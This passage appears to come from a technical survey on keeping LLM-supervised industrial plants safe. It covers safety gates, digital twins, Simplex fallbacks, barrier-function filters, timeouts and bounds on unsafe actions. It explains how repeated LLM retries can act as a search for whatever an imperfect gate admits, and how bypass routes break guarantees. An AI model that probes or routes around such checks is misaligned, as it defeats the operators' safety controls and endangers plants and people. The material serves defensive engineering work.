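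### How far ahead to simulate

Engineers can allow for some model error by leaving a safety margin below the limit. But the error usually grows with time, so the size of the margin depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the gate simulates. If the tank's true net inflow could exceed the twin's value by up to b, the predicted level could be too low by b·t/A after t minutes. With this allowance and a horizon of H minutes, the earlier rule for the tank becomes

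inflow ≤ outflow − b + A·(h_max − h)/H

The table gives the result at the present level of 2.8 m, with b = 0.05 m³ per minute in the last column.

| Horizon | Highest inflow with a perfect twin (m³/min) | Highest inflow with allowance for error (m³/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 5 minutes | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 8 minutes | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 30 minutes | 0.41 | 0.36 |

With an eight-minute horizon, the gate with the allowance accepts no more than the usual outflow. With a 30-minute horizon, it would reject even a proposal to hold the level steady. This is partly because the calculation assumes that the inflow stays constant throughout, although the LLM or an operator would normally adjust it sooner. With a long horizon, the gate therefore rejects many temporary actions that would be harmless.

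A simulation with a short horizon can miss damage that develops slowly. In one *OperAItor* scenario, a hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity, and an LLM without simulation repeatedly changed the throughput and the pressure setpoint, which upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The plant stopped about four hours into the run, after the original fault had gone. With the twin, which simulated 30 minutes ahead at each decision, the plant kept running. This is only one run of each, but it suggests that repeated short simulations can sometimes prevent a problem far beyond their horizon. However, Rosenthal's gate also repeated its 30-minute simulations and still allowed the drift to start.

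Another option is to compare the predicted margin with the margin if nothing changes. One of the *OperAItor* gates scales each margin so that it is 1 at the normal operating point and 0 at the limit, and rejects an action that lowers the smallest margin by more than 0.2. Suppose the tank's normal level is 2.0 m and its limit is 3.0 m. An action that would raise the level from 2.0 m to 2.3 m fails the test, even though 2.3 m is far from the limit. At 2.8 m the remaining margin is 0.2, so the test rejects only actions that would cross the limit anyway. A plant already close to its limit probably needs a smaller allowance.

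### Forecasting models in place of physical ones

Building a physics-based model of a whole plant is expensive, and running it can be slow. A learned forecasting model avoids the physical equations by predicting future measurements from past ones. In *Neuro-Agentic Control*, Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) used TimesFM, a general forecasting model from Google, to check an LLM's proposals for a water tank. Their data came from a water-treatment testbed that researchers use to study cyberattacks, and they added artificial rises and noise to the level readings.

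TimesFM forecasts the level for the next 24 time steps. If the forecast exceeds 1,000 mm, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate μ (a negative number) and a duration δ. The software then adds the effect of each proposal to the original forecast ŷ:

ŷ′(t) = ŷ(t) + μ·min(t + 1, δ)

For example, draining 20 mm per step for ten steps lowers the forecast by 20 mm at the first step and by 200 mm from the tenth step on. The software chooses the proposal with the lowest predicted peak. A full decision takes 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, much less time than the physical simulations in *OperAItor* take.

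TimesFM therefore predicts what the tank will do without intervention but does not simulate the intervention. The formula assumes that the valve opens and removes exactly the stated amount, so the adjusted forecast falls even if the valve is stuck. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also omits changes in inflow, hydraulic transients and sensor lag, and they suggest replacing it with a calibrated simulator.

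In 15 trials, TimesFM forecast eight breaches, and the chosen action brought the predicted peak below the limit in five of them. With an LSTM, an older type of neural network, the system forecast four breaches, and the chosen action brought the predicted peak below the limit in all four. Gopali and colleagues report these results as 33% and 27% of all trials, which makes TimesFM look better. As a share of forecast breaches, the results are 63% for TimesFM and 100% for the LSTM. The outcomes are adjusted forecasts, not measured water levels, so they don't establish which system would have protected a real tank.

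The rule for choosing an action is also weaker than a gate. In the three unsuccessful trials, the software selected the best available drain even though the predicted peak was still above the limit. That may be sensible in an emergency, but a gate would also need to call for help. The rule uses only the highest predicted level, so it does not prevent draining too much. A drain of 50 mm per step for 24 steps is within the permitted range, but would lower the forecast by 1,200 mm in a tank that holds about 1,000 mm of water.

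A learned model could do better if its training data showed how the tank responds to different valve positions, because it could then predict an action's effect directly. However, ordinary plant records contain few dangerous actions, so the model would have the least data on the proposals that are most important for a gate to reject.

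## Safety filters and fallback controllers

When a gate rejects a proposal, the plant still needs a command. Repeating the last accepted target, as Rosenthal's gate did in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, does not help if that target has already drifted. Runtime assurance avoids this by preparing a safe alternative in advance. Software monitors an untrusted controller and overrides it when necessary, either by switching to a simpler, trusted fallback controller or by changing the proposal just enough to make it safe.

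The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Onboard software detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, without needing to diagnose what was wrong with the pilot.

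For the same reason, engineers do not have to verify the override again when the untrusted controller changes, which is a large advantage with LLMs because their owners update them often. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the untrusted controller, and see runtime assurance as a supplement to that confidence.

### Switching while the fallback can still work

The best-known design is Simplex, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes as a 20-year-old architecture for process control. It combines a high-performance controller that has not been proved safe, a fallback controller that has been proved safe under stated conditions, and a decision module that chooses between them. The LLM would be part of the high-performance controller.

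The decision module has to switch to the fallback controller before the plant reaches its limit. Suppose the tank's fallback is to stop the pump, but the pump keeps delivering 0.9 m³ per minute for 30 seconds after the stop command. At 0.25 m per minute, the level rises another 0.125 m in that time. If the module switches only when the level reaches the 3.0 m limit, the water will peak at 3.125 m, so the module has to switch by the time the level reaches 2.875 m.

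The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits from then on. At an inflow of 0.9, a level of 2.9 m is within the limit but outside the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no braking will save it. In symbols, if C is the set of states within the limits, the recoverable set S is a part of C with the property that

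x(t₀) in S implies x(t) in S for all t ≥ t₀

when the fallback is in control. S therefore depends on the fallback as well as the plant. A pump that stopped within 6 seconds would extend it to 2.975 m.

The decision module checks the plant only at intervals, so it also has to predict the plant's state one interval ahead. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) let a delivery robot's high-performance controller stay in charge only if the predicted state at the next check is in S. With one check a minute, an inflow of 0.9 would raise the tank level from 2.8 m to 3.05 m by the next check, so the fallback has to take over immediately. With a check every six seconds, the LLM could keep control for another 18 seconds.

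### When both controllers are unproven

Finding S takes one multiplication for the tank. For plants with nonlinear behaviour there is no direct method for designing a trusted fallback and its switching rule, according to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their variant needs no information about the inside of either controller. It checks complete plans during operation, as follows:

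1. The untrusted controller proposes one command.
2. A second controller, which may also be unproven, adds a sequence of commands intended to bring the plant to a state where it can stay safely.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence, or calculates every state it could lead to if there are disturbances.
4. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and executes the first command. Otherwise it executes the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

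Suppose the LLM proposes an inflow of 0.9 for one minute and the second controller adds a command to stop the pump afterward. Because of the pump's delay, the tank fills for 90 seconds and reaches 3.175 m, so the module rejects the plan. An inflow of 0.5 would bring the level to only 2.875 m, so the module would accept that plan and keep the stop command ready in case the next proposal is unsafe.

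Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that Black-Box Simplex is safe. The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow. The proof holds however bad the LLM is, as long as the decision module has the plant's true state and a correct model. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision, but the same networks under Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

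A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, but it would be useless. A second theorem therefore shows that the untrusted controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a safe way out, the second controller always finds that way out, and the decision module always recognises it. Real components will sometimes fail to find or recognise a safe way out, and the system will then override a safe command.

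### Changing a proposal as little as possible

Simplex replaces the whole proposal, even if a slightly lower inflow would have been safe. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. It is a function b of the plant's state that is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit. The filter requires

db/dt ≥ −γb

where γ is a positive constant that engineers choose. Far from the limit, b may fall quickly. At the limit, where b is zero, it may not fall at all. Among the actions that satisfy this condition and that the equipment can carry out, the filter picks the one closest to the proposal. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the general definition, under which at least one such action has to exist in every state.

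For the tank, b is the remaining height below the limit and γ is 0.5 per minute. The calculation starts from the present level:

b = 3.0 − 2.8 = 0.2 m

The height shrinks as fast as the level rises, and the level rises at the net inflow divided by the cross-section of 2 m²:

db/dt = −(inflow − 0.4)/2

Putting both into the condition gives

−(inflow − 0.4)/2 ≥ −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1

Multiplying both sides by −2 reverses the inequality:

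inflow − 0.4 ≤ 0.2

inflow ≤ 0.6

The permitted value closest to 0.9 is 0.6 m³ per minute, so the filter sends that to the pump. It would have left a proposal of 0.5 unchanged.

With these numbers, the highest permitted inflow is 0.4 + b. It falls to 0.5 at 2.9 m and to 0.4, the same as the outflow, at 3.0 m. If the LLM's proposal stays at 0.9, the filter does not alter it below 2.5 m. Above that level, the remaining height halves about every 1.4 minutes but never reaches zero.

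This formula is the same as the earlier fixed rule for the tank, with γ in place of 1/Δt. A γ of 0.5 corresponds to two minutes between checks, and an inflow of 0.6 held for longer than that would take the level over the limit. The filter therefore has to run in the fast control layer and recalculate the inflow much more often than the LLM makes proposals. The calculation also assumes that the pump responds immediately. With the 30-second delay, the filter would need a lower limit.

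An error in the filter's model weakens the protection. If debris halves the outflow to 0.2 while the filter still uses 0.4, the level passes 3.0 m after about 83 seconds and approaches 3.2 m. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) describes the general case, in which a disturbed plant stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. The water is already at 2.8 m, and engineers would have to set the filter's limit at that level to allow for an error of this size.

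Sometimes no available action satisfies the condition. If the outlet is completely blocked and rain is filling the tank, the level will rise even if the pump stops. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) hands control to a fallback in such cases. Here the fallback would have to do something the filter cannot, such as opening an emergency drain.

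A filter can also keep a plant safe but prevent it from reaching its target. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses controllers that, without a filter, would always bring the plant to its target. With a filter added, the plant can settle at the wrong point or cycle endlessly.

### Monitors and timeouts

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of events. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at all times") and F ("at some later time") to ordinary logic. A rule for the tank might be

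G (level > 2.9 m → F≤30 s pump stopped)

Whenever the level exceeds 2.9 m, the pump has to stop within 30 seconds. A runtime monitor starts a timer when the level passes 2.9 m and reports a violation if the pump is still running when the timer expires. At an inflow of 0.9, the level would by then be 3.025 m, so the report would come too late to prevent the overflow.

Predictive monitors estimate what will happen next to give earlier warnings. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) suggests that LLMs could propose likely continuations, while a formally built monitor does the checking and ignores predictions it cannot verify. This is a vision paper without experiments, and Ferrando warns that calling an LLM may be too slow for real-time use.

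Temporal rules can also catch a series of actions that are individually acceptable. In one of Alhazmi's runs, five changes drained a vessel and caused a shutdown. A rule allowing three changes in six hours would have blocked the last two, although the first three might have been enough to cause the shutdown.

The best results with LLMs come from robotics. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) reports that Safety Guardrails, a system that checks robot plans against temporal rules and repairs the unsafe ones, cut unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%. For an LLM supervising a plant and acting every five minutes, a 2.5% rate would still mean about seven unsafe actions a day, though such an LLM would probably propose fewer unsafe actions to begin with.

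A monitor also has to do more than raise an alarm. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), runtime assurance in general needs a backup and a condition for switching to it.

One such condition is a timeout, because the LLM may answer late or not at all. Du and Chan treat a missed answer like a lost packet in a control network. They treat a hallucination as a disturbance, because it replaces good information with bad. Engineers can then use existing mathematics for delays, lost packets and disturbances. However, Du and Chan say the field's central open problem is the widespread lack of formal stability proofs for such systems.

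The right deadline depends on how long the last command remains safe. Suppose the tank is at 2.8 m with an inflow of 0.6, and nothing else is adjusting the pump. The level will reach 3.0 m in two minutes, and the pump needs 30 seconds to stop, so the fallback has to act within 90 seconds. GPT-5 nano averaged 118 seconds per decision with the digital twin in *OperAItor*, so it would often miss this deadline. The gate should discard late answers because they would be based on old readings.

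Rosenthal's software instead ends the control loop after a timeout, without a retry or a backup model. This is sensible in an experiment because every result then comes from the stated configuration, but a working plant would need another controller to take over. Mehmood and colleagues recommend time limits for both controllers and the safety check, and suggest running them on separate hardware so that a crash in one cannot stop the others.

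### One language model for each control loop

Another option is to give each LLM a narrow task and use fixed logic to resolve conflicts between them. *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) does this for dairy barn ventilation. Each control loop has its own LLM agent, whose prompt specifies the controlled variable, setpoint and priority. An orchestrator combines the agents' outputs using minimum and maximum selectors, which pass on the lowest or highest of their inputs.

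*Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) cites more than 60 years of industrial experience with selectors and explains them using a simulated barn with 80 cows and ordinary PI controllers (PID without the derivative term). Running the fan faster removes more carbon dioxide (CO₂) but also cools the barn. Normally the fan runs at 50%, the temperature should be at least 5 °C and CO₂ should be below 1,000 parts per million (ppm). These goals conflict in very cold weather, so there are two looser limits, a minimum of 0 °C and a maximum of 3,000 ppm, above which the cows become sick.

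A limit that needs a fast fan gets a maximum selector, and one that needs a slow fan gets a minimum selector. The most important limit comes last, closest to the fan. Leaving out the upper temperature limit of 20 °C, the result is

fan = max(C₃₀₀₀, min(T₀, max(C₁₀₀₀, min(T₅, 50%))))

where each symbol is the fan speed requested by the controller for that limit. Suppose that on a cold day T₅ is 5%, C₁₀₀₀ is 46%, T₀ is 24% and C₃₀₀₀ is 8%. Working outwards from the innermost bracket, the selectors give 5%, 46%, 24% and finally 24%. The barn stays at 0 °C, and CO₂ rises above 1,000 ppm.

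Skogestad's simulation shows which limit the controllers give up as the weather gets colder. The heater is at full power in the last three rows.

| Outdoors | In the barn | CO₂ (ppm) | Fan speed | What the fan holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 7.2 °C | 950 | 50.0% | Normal speed |
| −10 °C | 2.6 °C | 1,000 | 45.6% | CO₂ at 1,000 ppm |
| −20 °C | 0.0 °C | 1,492 | 24.4% | Temperature at 0 °C |
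| −40 °C | −6.4 °C | 3,000 | 9.7% | CO₂ at 3,000 ppm |

At −40 °C the cows freeze even though every controller works correctly. Selectors set the order in which limits are relaxed, but they cannot add heating capacity to the barn. On hot days the barn gets warmer than 20 °C even with the fan at 100%.

Nogueira and Skogestad tested their LLM version over four simulated days with weather from different seasons. The agents used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model that ran offline on a consumer graphics card, and made a decision every five minutes. The main reported result is that the agents produced an auditable record of their actions, with a written reason for each that could go into an operator's logbook. This helps with reviewing decisions, but it does not measure how often the barn exceeded its limits. The study also covers only one case, as Rosenthal points out.

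The safety claim is that the orchestrator resolves every conflict deterministically, whatever the LLMs produce. This is true of the fixed selectors, so no agent can change the priorities by arguing for its own limit. Nogueira and Skogestad also tried an orchestrator based on Claude, which worked at a slower pace. An LLM orchestrator does not provide the same guarantee unless fixed selectors still make the final choice.

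Even fixed selectors do not check whether the requested fan speeds are right. No later selector can override the agent for the 3,000 ppm CO₂ limit, so its mistakes are the most serious. If it wrongly requests 100% fan speed when it is −20 °C outside, the maximum selector will pass this on, and by the equations in Skogestad's model the barn will cool from 0 °C to about −11 °C within one five-minute interval. If it requests too low a speed at −40 °C, the fan will follow the temperature agent, and CO₂ will settle at about 4,300 ppm. A barrier function or a trusted fallback after the selectors could catch such errors, as could an ordinary controller in place of the LLM at the last selector.

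The conventional network is also a strong baseline. Its six PI controllers handle the same kind of conflict without a language model, and they switched smoothly in simulation. One-minute measurement delays made almost no difference, and three-minute delays caused only minor oscillations. The clearest addition from LLM agents is the written explanation.

### What the protection costs

Engineers can usually prove that recovery works from only part of the recoverable set, and the decision module has to treat everything outside that part as unsafe. If their proof for the tank's fallback controller covered only levels up to 2.7 m, the LLM would lose control at 2.8 m even if its proposal were harmless. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces these unnecessary interventions with several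 fallback controllers, each with its own proven region. The method does most of the calculation in advance. In tests that included a physical robot, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The approach should suit plants with slow processes, but proving the regions for a plant with many interacting units would be much harder than for a robot following a path.

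Rapid switching, or chattering, is a problem near the boundary. If the tank's level sensor fluctuates around 2.875 m, the decision module may repeatedly stop and restart the pump, which wears it out. Jäger and colleagues describe the same effect in barrier-function filters, where small fluctuations switch the constraint on and off. A common remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period during which the fallback controller stays active. The dwell time has to suit the plant, because ten minutes with the pump stopped would lower this tank's level by 2 m.

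Another remedy is to blend the two controllers' outputs gradually instead of switching. This gives smoother commands, but two sensible actions can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average of their commands steers straight at it. This makes it difficult to prove that every blend is safe.

Many fallbacks also depend on a simple safe state. A car can pull over and a drone can land. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in separate circles until people intervene. Stopping the tank's pump prevents an overflow, but the outflow then empties the tank in about 14 minutes. If the water cools a reactor, the fallback would have to keep controlling the level, which requires working sensors and a good estimate of the outflow.

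Finally, the fallback may not work for the fault that has occurred. Its proof depends on assumptions about the plant, and Jäger and colleagues (2025) stress that the decision module has to take these assumptions into account and switch before they stop being true. An equipment failure can break them without warning. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes versions of Simplex whose fallbacks compensate only for the kinds of model error their designers allowed for. If the pump's relay has stuck closed, for example, a stop command from any of these controllers will have no effect, and the tank will depend on its SIS's separate shut-off valve.

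## How retries and hidden plant states weaken a guarantee

A fallback can keep the plant safe but may interrupt production, so most designers let the LLM revise a rejected proposal before the fallback takes over. The gate returns the reason for the rejection, software adds it to the prompt, and the LLM tries again up to a fixed limit, which is four proposals per decision in *OperAItor*. This works well if the gate never accepts an unsafe proposal, but otherwise each retry is another chance for one to pass.

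### What retries can fix

Vyas and Mercangöz tested retries in July 2025, in the same study as their two-heater experiment. They represented a plant as a state machine, which is a list of operating states and the permitted transitions between them. An LLM had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation. Software then looked up each transition in the list, so the check was exact. If a transition was missing, the software reported the failure and the LLM tried again, up to five times.

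The abstract counts 180 state machines, but the tables cover ten sizes with 20 in each, which makes 200. The largest had 25 states and 300 transitions, with these results:

| Model | Valid at first attempt | Valid within five retries | Average retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 100% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 100% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 25% | 30% | 3.60 |

Of the 20 state machines of this size, GPT-4o solved four only after retrying, and Llama solved just one that way. If each Llama attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, six attempts would have solved about 82% of the machines. But most of Llama's retries repeated a route that the software had already rejected, even though the new prompt included an instruction to avoid those routes. The models ran at temperature 0, so any new answer had to come mainly from the changed prompt.

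These models are old, and a standard graph-search algorithm would solve all of these problems without an LLM. Later plant simulations by Vyas and colleagues also show the contrast between occasional slips and persistent errors. In their mixing plant, retries corrected every GPT-4o-mini run that needed correction after a clog, a leak or a pump failure, but only 44% of those with a degraded pump. In their reactor, when a cooling valve stuck nearly closed, the same model failed in six of ten runs despite retries. The newer GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten, typically after about two retries.

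The guarantee also depends on what happens when the retries run out. In the reactor experiment, a deterministic fallback took over after five retries, but the state-machine software kept the last route even if it was invalid.

Sometimes no safe action is available. In four of the 20 scenarios in *OperAItor*, the plant loses condenser cooling, and a search through a catalogue of single actions found none that would keep it within its limits, although a combination of actions might. If every available action is unsafe, an exact gate will reject them all until the system calls for help. With an imperfect gate, more retries can only raise the chance of admitting an unsafe action.

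### How false admissions add up

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate how quickly this chance grows. Suppose a gate accepts any given unsafe proposal with probability α, so it rejects it with probability 1 − α. If its errors on different proposals are independent, it rejects k unsafe proposals in a row with probability (1 − α)ᵏ. The probability that it accepts at least one of them is therefore

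1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

In their example, the errors are independent because the gate judges each action by a separate noisy measurement. Without independence, the worst case is kα, capped at 1, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. Retries add no risk if the gate either accepts all the unsafe proposals or rejects them all. The table shows the three cases for α = 5%.

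| Unsafe proposals tried | Errors always coincide | Independent errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| 6 | 5% | 26% | 30% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

If the gate is deterministic and the readings haven't changed, resubmitting an identical proposal adds no risk. Varied proposals are riskier because one of them may fall into a gap in the rules. *Bounded Loops* (2026) derives the same formula but warns that attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the model adapts to each rejection. The loop then acts as a search for whatever the gate will accept. Published reliability figures often omit the number of permitted retries, so two systems with the same α look equally safe even if one allows four attempts and the other fifty.

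These figures assume that every proposal is unsafe. For a mixture, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the probability that the proposal finally accepted is wrong. Let a be the probability that an attempt is right and accepted, and b the probability that it is wrong and accepted. If software retries until the gate accepts something, the answer is

b / (a + b)

Suppose a gate accepts 90% of safe proposals and 5% of unsafe ones. On a routine alarm, where 80% of the LLM's proposals are safe, 72% of all proposals are safe and accepted, and 1% are unsafe and accepted, so 1.4% of accepted proposals are unsafe. On a difficult alarm, where only 10% are safe, those figures are 9% and 4.5%, so a third of accepted proposals are unsafe. The same gate is therefore much less reliable when fewer of the LLM's proposals are safe. Even at the routine rate, 50 accepted proposals have about a 50% chance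 of including at least one unsafe action.

Requiring two checks to agree can help. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the share on the difficult alarm falls from 33% to 2.7%. The average number of attempts rises from about 7 to 12, and the plant may not have time for the extra attempts. If the checks share errors, as LLM judges tend to, the improvement will be smaller.

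In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on programming problems. They let models retry until a program passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger set to find incorrect programs that had passed. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy problems in the first few tries, so later attempts were mostly on hard problems, where a wrong program was more likely to pass the basic tests.

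They also calculated the best limit on the number of attempts. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of four models, even if computation was free. If the harm was great enough, the best limit was zero. These limits come from older models writing short programs, so they do not carry over to a plant. The same mechanism probably applies there, though, because a plant's LLM will also use most of its retries on the faults it handles worst.

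Engineers could keep the worst-case risk over ten attempts at 5% by reducing α to 0.5%, but a smaller α takes more test cases to demonstrate. According to *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), showing with 95% confidence that α is at most 5% takes about 59 separate unsafe cases with no false admissions. By the same calculation, 0.5% would take about 598.

The cases have to be different because a checker tends to repeat its mistake on the same task. In one test, an LLM judge made four false admissions, all on the same task. Counting every run separately gave an upper limit of 0.20 on α, but counting tasks gave 0.37. Running one tank scenario 59 times would be much weaker evidence than running 59 different scenarios once each.

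### Approving a set of actions in advance

Wan and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the gate computes the whole set of permitted actions before checking any proposal. For the tank at 2.8 m, with two minutes between checks and a pump that responds at once, the permitted inflows are 0 to 0.6 m³ per minute. If the LLM then proposes 0.9, 0.7 and 0.65 in turn, the gate rejects all three, and no number of further proposals can get an inflow above 0.6 accepted.

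The gate can still be wrong, for example because of a bad level reading, but the error is now in the set itself and does not grow with the number of attempts. Engineers therefore have to control the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. Wan and colleagues prove that this equals the worst-case probability of executing an unsafe proposal, because only actions in the set can reach the plant and a model might pick an unsafe action whenever the set contains one.

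The set has to stay fixed while the LLM retries. If the gate took a new noisy reading and recalculated the set for each proposal, each retry would add another chance of error, unless the allowance for sensor error covered all the readings together. Barrier functions already define a set of this kind, so retries don't weaken their guarantee if the plant's state is known and the plant model is correct.

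The other half of the remedy is to give the LLM no other route to the actuator. The plant executes a proposed action if that action is in the set and otherwise switches to the fallback. A second network connection to the pump would break this rule, and so would software that skips the check whenever the LLM reports high confidence. The software may use the LLM's suggestions to remove actions from the set, because removing actions cannot add an unsafe one.

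### A limit on violations over time

A working plant makes many decisions, so Wan and colleagues also bound the probability that it violates its safety limits at any point in a run:

P(any violation) ≤ Γ + Σ εₜ + η

Sensors rarely give the exact state, so the gate works with a range of possible states and permits only actions that are acceptable in all of them. If the tank's sensor is accurate to within 0.05 m, a reading of 2.8 m could mean a level as high as 2.85 m, so the highest permitted inflow falls from 0.6 to 0.55. Γ (gamma) is the probability that the true state is outside the range at some point during the run.

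εₜ (epsilon) is the probability that the gate makes a mistake at decision t and permits an action that is unsafe somewhere in the range. Even small values add up. With one decision every five minutes, an ε of 0.0001 contributes 2.9% a day. A gate that computes the set with a correct deterministic rule has an ε of zero, so Wan and colleagues recommend confining all the statistics to the estimate of the plant's state.

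η (eta) is the probability that the engineers' safety case fails, for instance because the fallback does not work from a state where it should. If none of the three kinds of failure occurs, every executed action is either an acceptable proposal or a fallback that can still work, and the plant stays within its limits. A violation therefore requires at least one of them, and the probability of that is no more than their sum.

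This argument rests on several assumptions:

- The LLM has no way around the gate.
- The safety case for the fallback holds with probability at least 1 − η, whatever the LLM proposes.
- The range contains the true state throughout the run with probability at least 1 − Γ, again whatever the LLM proposes.
- The sets of actions are regular enough for the probabilities to exist. This is automatic if the actions form a finite list, such as pump flows in steps of 0.01.

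The assumption about the range is probably the hardest to meet. As with conformal prediction, a range calibrated on one controller's records may not hold for another. Engineers also have to consider all the measurements together. If 13 measurements each have a 95% range and independent errors, all 13 ranges hold only 51% of the time.

In return, the bound still holds after any change of LLM, even in the middle of a run. It contains no term for the LLM's accuracy, and each of its terms allows for the worst possible proposals, including those of an adversary that can read the true state of the plant. A worse LLM would trigger the fallback more often and reduce production, but it would not raise the bound. The bound may not hold after a change to the plant, which can invalidate the range, the rule or the fallback.

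Wan and colleagues prove this result but do not test it on a plant. It also covers only one gate on one route to the equipment. If each control loop had its own LLM and gate, as the dairy barn's loops might, each gate's inferences about the plant would depend on the other gates' decisions, so engineers would have to work out the risk terms again.

### When two plant states look the same

Suppose the level sensor reads 2.8 m but may be 0.2 m too low, so the true level is either 2.8 m or 3.0 m. The LLM proposes an inflow of 0.6 m³ per minute, which would raise the level by 0.1 m per minute. This is acceptable until the next check in two minutes if the true level is 2.8 m, but the tank overflows immediately if it is 3.0 m.

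The gate receives the same reading whether the tank is full or the level really is 2.8 m, so it accepts the proposal with the same probability in both cases. If it always accepts, the full tank will overflow. If it accepts at most 5% of the time to protect the full tank, it will also reject the proposal at least 95% of the time when the level really is 2.8 m. More retries or a more capable LLM would not change this, because the reading does not show which case is true.

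Wan and colleagues express the general limit as

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the probability that the permitted set contains an unsafe action when the tank is full, and β is the probability that the gate rejects the inflow of 0.6 when it is acceptable. δ measures how much the gate's information differs between the two cases. It is 0 if the information is identical and 1 if the gate can always distinguish the cases. The probability of accepting the inflow can differ between the two cases by at most δ, so 1 − β cannot exceed ᾱ + δ.

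A second instrument raises δ. Suppose engineers add a float switch that detects a level of 3.0 m 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm, so δ is 0.9. A gate that accepts 0.6 whenever the switch is off will always accept it at 2.8 m and will accept it 10% of the time at 3.0 m. The false-rejection rate (0), the false-admission rate (0.1) and δ (0.9) add up to exactly 1, so any rule that lowered the false-admission rate would raise the false-rejection rate by at least as much.

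The gate can also gather information by testing the plant. If it stops the pump for a minute, the level should fall by 0.2 m. A stuck sensor would still read 2.8 m, which would reveal the fault. A sensor with a constant error of 0.2 m would read 2.6 m, as would an accurate one, so this test would not tell them apart.

The tank can still run safely without anyone knowing which level is right. Engineers might be able to prove in advance that the level cannot be 3.0 m, for instance because an overflow pipe keeps it lower. Otherwise the gate can permit only actions acceptable at both levels. An inflow of 0.4 would hold the level steady in either case, and anything less would lower it. But if the downstream process needed an inflow of at least 0.5, no action would be acceptable at both levels, and the fallback would have to take over.

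Better measurements would allow a wider choice. The companion paper *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026) calculates how good they need to be. With normally distributed sensor noise and limits of 5% on both false admissions and false rejections, the two states must be at least 3.29 standard deviations apart. To separate 2.8 m from 3.0 m in one reading, the tank's sensor would need a standard deviation of about 0.06 m or less. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m, averaging three independent readings would be enough, although this would not remove a constant error.

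They also show that telling two particular states apart may not be enough to approve an action. An accurate level sensor could distinguish a tank at 2.8 m with a normal outlet from one at 3.0 m with a blocked outlet. But without an outflow measurement, it would not show whether an inflow of 0.6 is safe at 2.8 m, because the outlet could be partly blocked at that level too. In their numerical example, measuring only one quantity is the best way to tell two states apart, but the gate can then never approve the action. The best allocation for approving it uses 63% of the measurements on that quantity and 37% on another.

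Ambiguities also occur in *OperAItor*, where a restricted hydrogen vent and a pressure sensor that reads too low have similar early symptoms. When the monitoring software first confirmed a fault, a rule-based diagnosis ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. All three methods ranked at least one true fault in their top three in every scenario. A gate could therefore require an action to be acceptable under all three leading diagnoses, although it might still miss one of the faults when several occur together. *OperAItor* did not test such a gate.

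## Proving properties of control programs and plans before they run

The checks described so far have to produce a result while the plant is running, often from incomplete measurements. When the LLM writes a program or plan offline, a verification tool can check the finished version before the plant runs it. The LLM might write a different program if prompted again, but engineers load only the version they verified.

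An offline proof can also cover every sequence of inputs that a program could receive, whereas a rule applied during operation checks one action in one state. However, the proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down, and it may not hold for the real program if the tool's model of it is inaccurate.

### A two-line program with a hidden fault

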